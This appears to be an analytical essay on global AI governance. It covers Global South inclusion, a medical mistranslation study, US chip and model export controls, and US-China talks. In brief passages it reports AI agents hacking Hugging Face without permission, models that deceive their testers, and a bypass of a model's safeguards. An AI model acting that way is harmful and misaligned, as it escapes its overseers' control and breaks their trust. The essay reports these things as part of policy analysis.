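In *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* (2026), Santosh Sidgel, who runs a digital rights organisation in Nepal, found the event useful but thought it gave too little attention to the realities of developing countries and to groups such as Indigenous people. Sidgel could attend only because an outside project provided support, so even an open invitation does little for organisations that can't afford to travel.

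The Dialogue's main weakness is that it makes no decisions, so governments have nothing to amend or block. At a UN summit in Geneva that week, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

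Some critics see companies as a bigger problem than governments. In a joint statement before the Dialogue, published by CIPESA (2026), two coalitions of campaigners from the Global South said that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". They blame a handful of American and Chinese companies for taking minerals, cheap labour and data from poorer countries without giving them a voice. They say the many AI summits have failed to tackle this, and ask for a publicly owned computing facility that researchers in the Global South could use. Including their governments in decisions about AI would satisfy them only if governments could control the companies.

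### Who "we" are

In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body, reviews a long book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. He finds the word "we" in it more than 400 times. Many proposals explain why "we" need global rules, but Chesterman argues that this doesn't explain why the people with the power to make such rules would do so.

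Power over AI is divided between companies and governments. Companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments control markets and some essential supplies, as American limits on chip exports show, but they often do not give companies orders. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, governments commit to bringing their digital laws into line with international law but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. Companies and governments also want different things. Chesterman observes that major changes to international institutions have usually followed a catastrophe, as the UN followed the Second World War, although countries did act quickly to protect the ozone layer.

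Chesterman's objection applies to some advocates much more than to others. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks "governments" to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026, without saying which of them would lead or what they would gain. In early December no such agreement was in sight. ControlAI names the governments it wants to act and writes bills for their legislators. It could fairly reply that lobbying is meant to give powerful people a motive they lack. But this reply works only if ControlAI concentrates on the powerful, and critics in the Global South dislike it for doing so.

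Chesterman's point is equally awkward for those critics, because including Togo in decisions about AI would not give anyone more control over OpenAI. Chesterman thinks more countries should take part, mainly because rules with gaps would fail, but regards the power of private companies as the larger problem.

### How the advocates would widen participation

Some safety advocates come from the countries missing from these decisions. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, published shortly before the Paris summit, sets out six reasons to include the Global South. Podar, Baffour and their colleagues, who come from India, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Bangladesh, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Uzbekistan and the United States, wrote it for the youth group Encode. Several of the reasons resemble Sumaya Nur Adan's, but the paper supports them with cases of varying quality from other fields.

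The report's strongest example is toxic waste. In the 1980s companies shipped it from rich countries to poor ones with weak environmental laws, until governments agreed on the Basel Convention. Under that treaty an exporter needs the consent of the receiving country, so poor countries gained the power to block shipments, not just take part in meetings. The Chinese milk scandal of 2008 is a weaker example. Contaminated milk powder harmed more than 300,000 children, and two dozen countries banned Chinese products, which the report takes as proof that one country's weak rules can hurt everyone. But the failure was in the country that made the product, which is a reason to start with the producers. The UN's migration compact, the report's example of an agreement that struggled for legitimacy, undercuts its argument. Nearly every country could help negotiate the compact, and the governments that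 pulled out, such as those of the United States, Australia and Austria, were mostly from rich countries.

Podar and colleagues offer three explanations for countries' absence from the summits: they weren't invited, they lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda left out their concerns. To address the lack of invitations and the gaps in the agenda, they suggest that hosts consult absent governments after each summit and let them propose subjects for the next. This would cost little, but it would come too late to change what had already been agreed. To address the lack of capacity, they want rich countries to help set up safety institutes in the Global South, starting with a study of the obstacles within six months.

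According to Xinhua, Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel, told the Dialogue that countries in the Global South generally lack the ability to evaluate models, audit their security and set standards. An institute in Accra would have no right to inspect an unreleased American model, but it could test open models, which are only months behind. It would also let Ghana's negotiators check what companies tell them.

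*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposes a more formal structure for the summits, with two tracks. A core group would discuss the risks of advanced AI, and a wider group of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public. Countries could qualify for the core group through their AI industry, their experts or their laws on AI. The leading AI companies would also join this group, perhaps as observers. The paper's 30 authors include Bengio, Adan, several Chinese scholars and staff of GovAI, the Future of Life Institute and Google DeepMind. They did not all agree with every recommendation.

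Restricting core membership would keep the talks on advanced AI small enough to make progress, and hosting would rotate among regions where possible. But only core members could host a summit or vote on the host, and they alone would set the agenda on advanced AI. Countries outside the core would be invited but have little other role, while Google and OpenAI would take part in the more important talks. The proposal includes a periodic review of the entry criteria. A further criterion could admit countries that face serious harm from advanced AI without building any, which would bring in some governments that have no developers to protect.

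Other advocates have focused on the UN. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation, held an event with Beijing's Tsinghua University at the Geneva Dialogue. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, and Zeng Yi jointly led the World Internet Conference's project, whose 2025 report called for a global system with the UN at its centre. The Chinese government also favours such a system, so Western advocates who support it may find US policymakers less willing to listen to them.

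### Breadth, speed and power

Small meetings have produced results faster than the UN. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit, and AI companies made their safety commitments six months later. The UN took almost two years to go from its advisers' proposal to the first Dialogue.

But much of what the small meetings achieved didn't last. The companies' promises were voluntary, and by 2025 Britain and the United States had both renamed their institutes. According to Chesterman, many people who attended the Paris summit thought it was more like a trade show than a meeting about managing AI. A wide membership slows some kinds of work more than others. The UN panel's members come from every region, yet they finished their first report in three months because they only had to describe the evidence, not bargain over what each country would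 give up.

The usual argument against UN forums is that they have no influence over the states that matter. CSIS concludes that American opposition makes the Dialogue much less relevant in the near term, and Tomas Lamanauskas, a senior UN telecoms official, said in Geneva that binding global rules are essentially unachievable in the present climate. Both are probably right. But Washington also refused to sign the Paris statement, which came from a summit outside the UN, so for now a smaller forum would not do much better. The argument is a stronger reason to lobby Washington directly than to choose the G7 over the UN. If a later administration wanted a treaty, a small group would again have an advantage.

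Countries can also influence the technical standards that companies use to test their products. In 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, adopted what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models on which many AI products depend. A Chinese state-backed academy leads work to turn it into a testing system. Such standards are usually voluntary, but companies often follow them to gain access to markets, and whoever writes the tests helps decide which models count as safe. Stokel-Walker quotes a Western engineer who complained that the Chinese had planned for this while Western executives no longer knew what the agency was. Any country can take part in this work, but most poor countries have few engineers to send.

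As an affordable step, Sidgel suggests that countries in the Global South agree on common positions before the Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, so that they can bargain as a group. African governments did this to win the 2023 vote on a UN tax convention, but the United States walked out of the talks on the convention in February 2025.

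## Whose harms count as a safety problem

Governments that join these talks late find that others have largely settled how the talks define "safety". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Geneva Dialogue that if countries align how they test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety will travel with the technology. Later that month, Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, objected in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that countries don't yet agree on what safety is. Orembo also sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

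Orembo separates two kinds of risk. Model risk is harm from what a system can do, such as deceiving people, hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risk is harm from how and where people use it. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans, and an automated welfare system that gives claimants no way to appeal. She takes both kinds seriously, but says AI safety institutes and most international efforts concentrate on model risk. A model can pass all their tests and still do harm in another country, because institutions and languages there are different.

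She calls deployment risks existential for the people whose livelihoods they threaten. Safety advocates usually keep that word for the extinction or permanent ruin of humanity, so the two sides can misunderstand each other. Both model risks and deployment risks can be present or future. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July did harm through their capabilities, which is a model risk, while the collapse of a country's call-centre industry would be a deployment risk that lies mostly in the future.

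### What the delegates and the scientists said

The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the Dialogue's session on safety, lasted just under three hours on 7 July. The organisers framed it around making national rules compatible, which left little room to ask what the rules should protect people from. According to Orembo, a Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that evidence about risks becomes concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

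The Costa Rican point is the easiest to check, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) supports it. The panel found that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies lean towards large firms and formal jobs. The other two statements are more about power. The day before, Pakistan's IT minister had called for shared computing and open-source models, according to the country's Ministry of IT & Telecommunication (2026), so her government seems to want capacity at least as much as a new definition of safety.

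The panel also found that the Global South is more exposed to the misuse of AI, because it relies on foreign software and is less able to prevent attacks or recover from them. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may miss local forms of crime, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language. Orembo also credits the panel with warning that AI is least predictable in places with few resources, but the panel made the milder claim that gaps in data make systems perform worse in local contexts.

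The panel still took model risk seriously. The same report warns of systems that deceive their testers and of the lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous ones. It also says evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, setting and users, and not just the model. If safety institutes followed that advice, they would have to measure much of what Orembo says they miss.

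### From antibiotic to insecticide

Both Orembo and the panel mention a translation error in Tigrinya, a language of seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) tested Google Translate on Tigrinya and Amharic and found the error. The test used 250 sentences of general health information and 250 from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries for each language. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much harm a mistake could do, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their work.

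Across the two languages, 46.6 per cent of the discharge sentences and 38.5 per cent of the general ones were inadequate. The researchers chose sentences to show a wide range of errors, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. But some errors were consistent, such as "antibiotics" becoming "insecticide" in Tigrinya. According to one translation, a patient who had received antibiotics through a drip had received insecticide and was to take more by mouth at home. The researchers tried having a language model simplify the English, and then tried translating through Arabic, which Google Translate handles much better, but neither method corrected the word.

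Suppose a company builds a medical translator on a frontier model that has passed a safety institute's tests for dangerous capabilities. (Nobody ran such tests in the Tigrinya study.) The institute's staff checked whether the model could help design a pathogen, break into a network or deceive its evaluators. These tests would not reveal the mistranslation, because it comes from a lack of ability, and a model that did everything badly would pass them all.

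A much simpler test would catch it. Someone uses the model to translate a few hundred common medical phrases into Tigrinya, and a nurse or doctor who speaks the language reads the results. This requires very little computing power and no access to the model's inner workings. Nigatu's team of six did it with a public website. A health ministry or teaching hospital could do the same, and some health organisations already do something close to it. *TULUN* (2025) reports that Maluk Timor, in Timor-Leste, has to correct machine translations into Tetun substantially before using them. The developer should arguably pay for the test, since the developer decides which languages to offer.

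Checking the vocabulary reveals only the model's mistake. Whether that mistake harms a patient depends on the clinic, for instance on whether a nurse who reads Tigrinya sees the instructions before the patient takes them home. A full test would therefore include the people who use the translator and what they do when it is wrong.

Suppose instead that the company publishes a report admitting that it has never tested in Tigrinya. In Boston, the hospital's lawyers might read the report and insist on an interpreter, and a Tigrinya-speaking patient who was harmed could sue. A patient in a rural Ethiopian clinic will probably never see the report. The regulator may have nobody to read it, and a local court would struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign company. Orembo argues that disclosure works where courts, regulators and journalists act on it, and that safety frameworks tend to assume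 all of these are in place.

Disclosure still has some value in weak states. Publishing a product's failures can warn aid agencies and ministries against buying it, and Nigatu's findings reached a UN panel within eight months. Governments are also often the buyers of medical translation software, and they can require a test in local languages before buying, even where courts are weak. The power to refuse a purchase helps much less when nurses use a free website on their own phones.

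### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

Orembo calls the safety agenda incomplete. Deborah Raji made a stronger complaint about the Horizon fellows in Congress, that attention to extinction takes effort away from existing harms. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori master's student at the University of New South Wales, applied this complaint to the whole AI safety movement at a Brookings webinar in Washington, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). He said that the movement had failed because it had become "a form of technological theology", while data centres consumed power and water in a Pacific region already facing rising seas. The webinar accompanied a series of essays on safety and the Global Majority. Okolo (2025) introduced the series in *A new writing series* with the milder charge that safety discussions focus disproportionately on speculative existential risks and minimise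 present harms.

Neither measured how much effort was diverted. Kereopa-Yorke's figures concern the energy and water that data centres use, which would be a problem even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. Safety advocates don't build data centres, and the pause in AI development that some of them want would probably slow construction.

To show that concern about AI catastrophe diverts money or attention from present harms, a critic needs evidence that those harms would otherwise have received it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in 2025 in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public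 in two rich countries, but little evidence about a ministry with only four officials working on AI, who can't take on a new issue without dropping another.

The record of international meetings also counts against the claim in its general form. Extinction risk was most prominent at Bletchley in 2023, and later summits moved away from it. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes the Paris summit as a celebration of innovation and investment, and an African summit in Kigali that year as optimistic about development and less attentive to systemic risk. At Geneva the recurring themes included the divides between countries, capacity, human rights and children, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Less attention to extinction did not always mean more attention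 to people harmed by algorithms, such as those refused a loan, since at Paris the discussion turned largely to economic growth.

The critics have a better case about particular institutions. A safety institute has a fixed staff, and if they spend the year on biological and cyber risks, nobody there is checking welfare systems. Donors are harder to judge. Coefficient Giving spends far more on AI safety than most African research groups can hope to receive, but it also funds global health, and if it hadn't spent that money on AI safety, it might have bought mosquito nets rather than tests in Tigrinya.

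### Reasons of their own

Researchers from the Global South differ on what AI safety should cover. At the Brookings webinar, Craig Ramlal, from the University of the West Indies, wanted it to include economic resilience, control over local data and the environment. Maia Levy Daniel, speaking on Latin America, doubted that "AI safety" has a perfect Spanish translation. Grace Chege, of Kenya's ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in AI safety, defined it as preventing harm to society from frontier AI, including present risks that could grow. Ramlal's definition covers much of what matters to small island states, but it includes so much economic and environmental policy that a safety institute would struggle to decide where to start.

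ILINA researchers and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, have argued that poorer countries should worry about powerful AI for their own reasons. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) defined such AI as systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable tasks. They expected these systems within five to ten years and listed six dangers: economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, mass manipulation, the further subordination of local cultures, and AI that its developers fail to align with human values, which might lead to human extinction.

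Their economic argument is that AI will reduce the export income many poorer countries earn by offering cheap labour. AI would first replace office work that foreign companies have moved there, such as telemarketing and IT services, and later, through robots, some factory work. Companies would then bring the remaining work home, and most of the gains would go to the countries that own the AI. Each step is plausible, but the effect will differ greatly between countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an International Monetary Fund finding that jobs in emerging and developing economies are less exposed to AI than jobs in rich ones. A country of small farmers has less to lose directly than the Philippines, where call centres are a major employer.

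Abungu and colleagues point out that Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had most of the world's armed conflicts for decades, so those regions would suffer most if AI made war more frequent or more destructive. The UN panel can't help them assess this danger because military AI is outside its remit.

Five of the six dangers could arise even if developers kept perfect control of their systems. They come from using powerful technology where states are weak, jobs are insecure or conflicts already exist, so they are deployment risks in Orembo's sense, but on a much larger scale. Only the sixth depends on developers failing to align AI with human values, and if that failure led to extinction, Kenyans and Americans would both die. A Kenyan official could therefore accept all of Orembo's criticism and still want someone to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

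Abungu was affiliated with a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and another of the paper's five authors worked at GovAI. The paper therefore comes partly from within the advocates' movement. This doesn't weaken its reasoning, but the paper can't show that African governments in general share the concern. The authors accept that poverty, conflict and weak institutions take up much of these governments' attention and resources.

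### Shared tools and scarce staff

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan argue that local safety capacity would help with development as well as with advanced AI. They cite the 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and, by their account, cost about 2.4 per cent of the country's annual GDP. The criminals did not use frontier AI, and a government that learns to withstand such attacks will be better prepared when AI makes them cheaper. Their other main example, Kenya's mobile payment service M-PESA, supports the argument less clearly. They say that security and institutional backing won users' trust, but Kenya's central bank also let the service start in 2007, years before there was a law on payment systems, so supporters of light regulation could cite it just as easily.

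Testing is the most obvious shared tool. Jam Kraprayoon, who contributed to the Brookings series, told the webinar that scam centres in places such as Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people and could use AI to write messages and clone voices. He wanted regional experts to help test models, partly because users can sometimes get around safeguards by writing in a less common language. A team of Burmese speakers could check both whether a model refuses to write a scam in Burmese and whether it gives correct medical advice.

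Incident reporting can serve both purposes too. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents, and the EU will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious ones. One national office could receive both a hospital's report of a dangerous translation and a bank's report of an attack by an AI agent. The bank will notice its loss, but a patient may never learn why a treatment failed. Orembo therefore wants local civil society groups, which often hear of such harms first, to take part in the system.

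She also proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, because few African countries could staff one alone. The UN panel likewise suggests national and regional institutes. The two agendas would compete for a regional institute's resources, and a staff of 20 could not do both well. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen takes biologists, strict security and preferably access to the model before release, which companies give voluntarily and mostly to a few rich governments. Testing medical translations takes clinicians who speak the languages involved.

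It would probably do best to start with products already in use in Africa and leave most of the pathogen tests to others. A model can provide much the same information about pathogens in Accra as in London, so a British result is useful to Ghana if Britain shares it. But a British test of how well a medical chatbot works in English is almost no guide to how well it works in Twi. Guterres's hope that safety will carry over from one country to another is therefore reasonable for some model risks but much less so for deployment risks. Even tests for dangerous capabilities may need repeating in local languages, because safeguards can fail in those languages.

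The two agendas can also conflict. African developers need open models that they can adapt to their own languages. But users can also remove an open model's safeguards, so many safety advocates want limits on releasing the most capable ones. In the Tigrinya study, Nigatu and colleagues could not repair Google's translator because the company keeps the underlying model closed, yet the open model they tried in a pilot translated even worse. A limit on only the most dangerous models would not affect smaller translation models. But it would still hurt African developers if the best model for adapting to Tigrinya could also help someone attack a power grid.

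## Export controls, China and the charge of serving American power

Export controls are government limits on selling or giving access to chips, chip-making equipment or AI models abroad. They are meant to keep technology from foreigners, whereas a limit on dangerous open models would deprive African developers of useful tools as a side effect. Some safety advocates support export controls. Critics charge that by backing these controls and an American lead, part of the safety community has helped one state keep a technology from others in the name of safety.

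Advocates who sincerely fear extinction can still help the United States dominate other countries, so their sincerity does not answer the charge that they serve American power. But export controls that benefit the United States may also make other countries safer. Whether the charge is fair therefore depends on what the advocates supported, who lost access to the restricted technology and whether the controls reduced the danger.

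### Who supports controls, and why

The charge of serving American power best fits the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's lobbying arm. In its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, executive director Varun Krovi urges policymakers to adopt a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The strategy would secure chips and models against rogue actors and expand American chip manufacturing so that the country stays ahead. Krovi lists "U.S. leadership" among the aims. But under the strategy, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, a threat that would apply equally to the United States and China.

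Anthropic, a company with close ties to the safety movement, has also supported chip controls. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that well-enforced controls could give the United States and its allies a lasting lead over China. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would gain commercially from that lead.

Other proposals, including the Sanders-Casar bill and Andrea Miotti's plan for a coalition of strong countries, would use export controls against foreign superintelligence projects while banning such projects at home. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty also restricts chips. These plans would end the American race for superintelligence, so it is odd to accuse them of serving it. They could still leave countries outside the agreement with fewer chips and no vote.

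The best-known public statements, including the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence on extinction and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition, don't mention chips. This probably made it easier for people who disagree about China to sign them. Risto Uuk, the institute's head of European policy, criticised one American control in June 2026, but he wanted clearer and stronger regulation in its place and said nothing against chip controls in general.

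### India in the second tier

The Biden administration announced its Framework for AI Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the framework to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. It let the United States and 18 partners buy advanced chips almost freely, and barred China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes from buying any. For most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, it capped the total computing power that each country could import, usually at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips up to the end of 2027.

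A company in a middle-tier country such as India could buy more than six times the country's entire chip allowance, but only if the US Commerce Department certified it. To qualify, the company had to review its business with embargoed countries and meet American security standards.

No country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia was in the top tier. How carefully these countries regulated AI had little to do with their exclusion. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the framework, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, said the administration wanted to keep the largest data centres in the United States and stop chips from reaching China. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad or building their own data centres there, notably in Malaysia. Stopping this would have some value for safety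 if China's developers were the main danger. Keeping data centres in America is a commercial and strategic aim, though it would also leave safety inspectors with fewer places to visit.

The caps never took effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would repeal the framework because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. India's objections may have contributed to the decision, but the official reason was harm to American companies.

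The formal repeal came only in November 2026, in a rule that also created new restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government thinks too many chips go from there to China (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). They already needed one for about 40 other countries (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). In the five new countries, recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). An exporter could therefore supply an Amazon data centre in São Paulo without a licence but would need one to supply a Brazilian competitor.

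The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere must get American permission before it uses these chips to give a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. The American government therefore has a say in which customers a data centre in Brazil may serve, even though Brazil keeps its legal authority over the building.

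### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either one. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Both models ran on the same underlying system, but Fable had extra safeguards for public use, while Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners for cyber defence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The department had previously told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export.

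Anthropic could not quickly tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It considered this problem minor because other public models could find the same software flaws. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) says Amazon had reported the problem.

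On 26 June the department let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that the company had added safeguards and promised the government wider early access to future models. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners.

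Washington treated its allies no better than its rivals. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was refused, and that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. President Macron of France said his country would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. He also called the order a useful warning about the dangers of AI but thought the reaction was partly "strictly nationalist", according to the Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports that Canada's leader complained about relying on a few powerful American companies.

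In *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies" (quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). The government had assumed that Britain could be sovereign without owning every layer of a technology if it had enough leverage over its partners. The committee thought the American order exposed the weakness of this assumption, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. The Oxford researchers estimate that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing power but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent. An American order to a cloud company could therefore affect computers already in Britain.

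The order was a badly designed safety measure, because a way around safeguards is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Lagos. It also cut off people who had helped make Fable safer. Britain's AI Security Institute had spent weeks before the release looking for weaknesses in the safeguards, alongside the US government. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders, and more than 170 technology executives made a similar complaint in an open letter.

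Safety advocates do not seem to have asked for the order, and Uuk called it "hasty and uninformed". But some want the government to have a power like the one it used. The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar bill would create one, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set out in law. The events of June showed how an administration might use such a power against foreigners. A law could reduce that risk by requiring officials to publish their evidence and to judge a model by what it can do, regardless of who uses it.

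### Have controls made AI safer?

Supporters of export controls say the controls leave fewer developers to bring into an agreement. The United States has a large lead over China in computing power. The controls probably account for some of that lead, as does heavy spending by American companies. But they have not stopped China from competing. Smugglers get round them, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. At most, the controls have made it harder for a third or fourth country to catch up, and any serious agreement would still have to include China.

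Washington might also trade its export controls for a treaty. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes a bargain that has already involved such controls. In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Both governments then shelved these measures in a trade truce. This shows that export controls can get a rival to negotiate and that China has leverage of its own, but the bargain did nothing for AI safety. Trump said in November 2026 that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. He does not seem to have asked for any safety commitment in return.

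Using this leverage would be awkward for advocates who also want to keep China behind, especially those who think the American lead is essential to safety. Export controls are useful in a negotiation only if Washington is willing to lift them. If it did so in exchange for a Chinese promise to develop AI more slowly, and China broke that promise, Washington could not take back the chips it had already sold.

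The case that controls prevent misuse is stronger for chips than for access to models. Training a frontier model takes many chips, so restricting them limits how many groups can build one. But anyone with enough hardware can run an open model that a Chinese company has released. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says attackers are using Chinese models. Blocking a closed American model may push its foreign users towards open Chinese models, which nobody monitors.

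Critics also say that export controls intensify the race. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, well before the main American controls of 2022, so the controls can't have caused the policy, though they must have made it more urgent. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are still many years behind. If he is right, the controls have made China more determined to produce its own chips but have slowed its progress for now.

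The effect of export controls on American politics may matter more. One argument for an American lead is that it would give the United States time to slow down and work on safety. Trump drew the opposite conclusion in September. He said that those who want to slow AI down "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the lead at a year or more and ruled out "putting on brakes". That lead would be long enough for the slowdown Amodei now proposes, but export controls cannot make a president use the time that way.

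There is some evidence that export controls make Beijing suspicious of AI safety talks, and they have made talks more difficult without preventing them. At the first official discussion of AI risks between the two countries, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials protested against American restrictions. Yet six months later the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new chip rule took effect in November 2026, on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, but the meeting went ahead. Guo Shan, of the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely. She blamed a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, which had left Beijing unsure whom in Washington to talk to.

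### Scientists, safety bodies and Beijing's proposals

Scientists have found it easier to agree than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in October 2023, with later meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. At the Beijing meeting, in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive its makers about such abilities. In Venice that September, they called for research on ways to verify that countries keep such promises.

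These meetings partly rebut the charge, because they include people from China, which American controls are meant to hold back. But the participants can't commit their governments to anything. A Chinese professor with official connections may tell the leadership what foreign colleagues fear, but this is hard for outsiders to confirm.

China also has organisations that work on the same dangers. Concordia AI, in Beijing, publishes reports in English on Chinese safety research and advises companies. In July 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together leading universities and laboratories, represents the country in talks with foreign safety institutes. None of these bodies could campaign against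 its own government as ControlAI does, so Western advocates who work with them gain expertise and contacts without gaining a protest movement in China.

Officially, Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. A year later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China had already objected to exclusive groups and to unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of technology, which clearly include American export controls.

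This position appeals to governments that Washington put in its second tier, and it serves China's interests. A rule against disrupting supply would give Chinese companies the chips they lack, though Beijing's limits on rare earth exports showed that it will restrict supply when it has something others need. A body in Shanghai would give China a large role in setting the agenda. China also risks little by supporting UN oversight while the United States is sure to refuse it. Western advocates can still test the offer, for example by asking whether China would let foreign inspectors into its own data centres.

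### What a deal between two powers would settle

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The governments planned their next exchange for November.

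The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is a modest step. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. The channel would likely be used if, for example, an AI agent got into another country's computers without permission.

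In Shenzhen the leaders went a little further, agreeing, according to Bessent, that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He did not explain how either side would check this. Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

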